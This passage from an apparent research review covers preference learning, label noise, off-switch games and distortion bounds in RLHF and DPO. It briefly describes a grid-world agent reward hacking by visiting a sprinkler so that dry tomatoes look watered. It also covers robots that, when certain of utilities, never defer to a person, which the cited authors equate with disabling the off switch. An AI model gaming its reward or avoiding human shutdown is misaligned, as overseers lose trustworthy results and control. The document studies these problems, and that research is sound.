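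Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have the final say. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. They also prove that a robot with no uncertainty about U never gains by asking a person who makes logit errors. Giving the robot more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes it ask more often but also less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need to balance these two effects.

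Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, obtained similar results with a simulated robot. In each of 1,000 simulations, the robot estimated a person's utilities from 30 noisy choices between options, then decided whether to act, do nothing or ask. When it kept only its best estimate, it never asked. With each of three methods that tracked uncertainty, it asked some of the time, and the results differed little between methods. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so a system that relied on it alone would have no reason to ask. They also show that if asking carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of the utilities will not ask even a perfectly reliable person.

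They equate not asking with disabling the off switch, although a real system could act without asking and still have a working switch. Their robot was also given the person's noise level, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the study of wrong models of the person to future work, so neither study measures the harm from misjudging β.

### Noise and misjudged noise

Noisy labels do harm even when developers know exactly how noisy they are. Suppose a feature of an answer has a benefit of 1 and a drawback of 0.6, so a developer should include it. The developer estimates the benefit from labels comparing answers with and without the feature, and includes it if the estimate exceeds 0.6. The table shows how often the developer makes the right decision.

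| Number of labels | True β of 1, known | True β of 0.5, known | True β of 0.5, assumed to be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 84% | 32% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 99.9% | 7% |

More labels compensate for noisy choices, but if the developer misjudges how noisy the choices are, more labels make the resulting error more certain. The developer in the last column estimates the value at about 0.5, and with more labels that estimate falls below the cost more reliably.

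Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when labels are noisier than the learner assumes. They used a small grid world in which an agent should water tomatoes. The hand-written reward is flawed because all the tomatoes look watered when the agent visits a sprinkler, even if they are dry. The method compares whole runs by the agent with runs by a reference policy, learns a correction from simulated preferences and adds it to the hand-written reward.

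The learner assumed a temperature of 1. Performance did not suffer when the labels had a temperature of 1.1, but it got worse at 2. The smaller change was a mild test, because people who label a pair correctly 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 would still do so 88% of the time at 1.1, compared with 75% at 2. The results do not show where between 1.1 and 2 the harm begins.

They also don't show how much of the harm came from the wrong assumption. Doubling the temperature produces more wrong labels, which would hurt any learner. It also makes the labels imply reward differences half their true size, while any part of the hand-written reward that the learner leaves alone keeps its full size. Researchers could separate the two effects by training another agent on the same noisy labels with an assumed temperature of 2. Any improvement would show how much harm came from misjudging the noise,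 and the remaining shortfall would be due to the noise itself.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied the harm from noise itself. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a share p of the answers suits any given prompt, and a developer has M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence. However clean the labels are, no method can raise the average reward by more than

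σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

For noisy labels, they prove that with well-chosen comparisons a developer can gain at least

C × σ √(min{K, ln(p√(2M))}),

provided that p√(2M) is at least 4. The factor C depends only on β × σ, or in other words on how large the noise is compared with the variation in rewards. The unit of reward cancels in this product, so doubling both the temperature and the spread of rewards leaves the guarantee, as a share of σ, unchanged.

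The proof ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, so it needs no estimate of β. At any fixed level of noise, the reward lost through ranking mistakes shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons grows. This supports the view that misjudging β does little harm when there is a single reward and only the ranking matters. However, where data are the limiting factor, more labels bring slow progress, since raising M from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases √(ln M) by only 41%.

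Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern with a large reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices, then used best-of-N selection with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. In one version, the large model always chose the answer with the larger reward. In the other, it chose by the logit rule, which changed 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest model, a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best reward achieved without noise and 95.1% with it.

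The noise-free version is also an extreme case of misjudged β, because the labels had an infinite β while the training formula used a β of 1. The predicted pattern still held, but the researchers picked the N that gave the highest true reward for each reward model. Developers can only approximate that choice because they never observe the true reward.

### Lost average utility

Even a perfect estimate of β may not be enough to find the answer that is best for people on average. Gölz and colleagues consider users with different tastes, all of whom follow the logit rule with the same β. Each user values every answer between 0 and 1. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy that a method produces, in the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

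(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

even with unlimited users. This is 1.08 at a β of 1, 2.5 at a β of 5 and 5.0 at a β of 10.

The loss arises because the logit curve flattens at large differences in utility. Suppose β is 5, about 20% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group chooses A over another answer 99% of the time, while the second rejects it only 62% of the time. Overall, A wins half of its comparisons, as does every other answer, even though A's average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. If there are many answers, a method cannot tell which one is A.

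Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that this loss grows as choices become more consistent, because nearly error-free choices no longer reveal how strong people's preferences are. As β approaches zero, the bound approaches 1, which means no loss. But such noisy choices require far more data, because the sampling error in the guarantee by Gölz and colleagues grows as β falls.

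Distortion also depends on the training method. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit would beat in head-to-head comparisons. For RLHF and DPO, worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large and there is no KL limit. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with β.

Suppose, for example, that β is 10 and two users in 10,000 value answer B at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve C, which almost always wins. B beats C slightly more often than A does because those few users almost always choose it, so the fitted reward ranks B above A. If the reference policy almost never gives C, the KL limit prevents the trained policy from giving C often, and RLHF shifts the policy towards B. The average utility of B is 0.0002, compared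 with 0.1 for A.

This failure occurs only when the compared answers differ greatly from those the reference policy usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared answers and the policy's answers come from the same source. The failure also arises because the single reward model treats disagreement as noise, and correcting β would not prevent it.

Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the KL limit allows the model to give it, the distortion for that group can approach 1 whatever β is. Their method uses what a system knows about its users to give different answers to different groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used other ratings to measure utility.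 In the worst-served group, the distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mix of answers.
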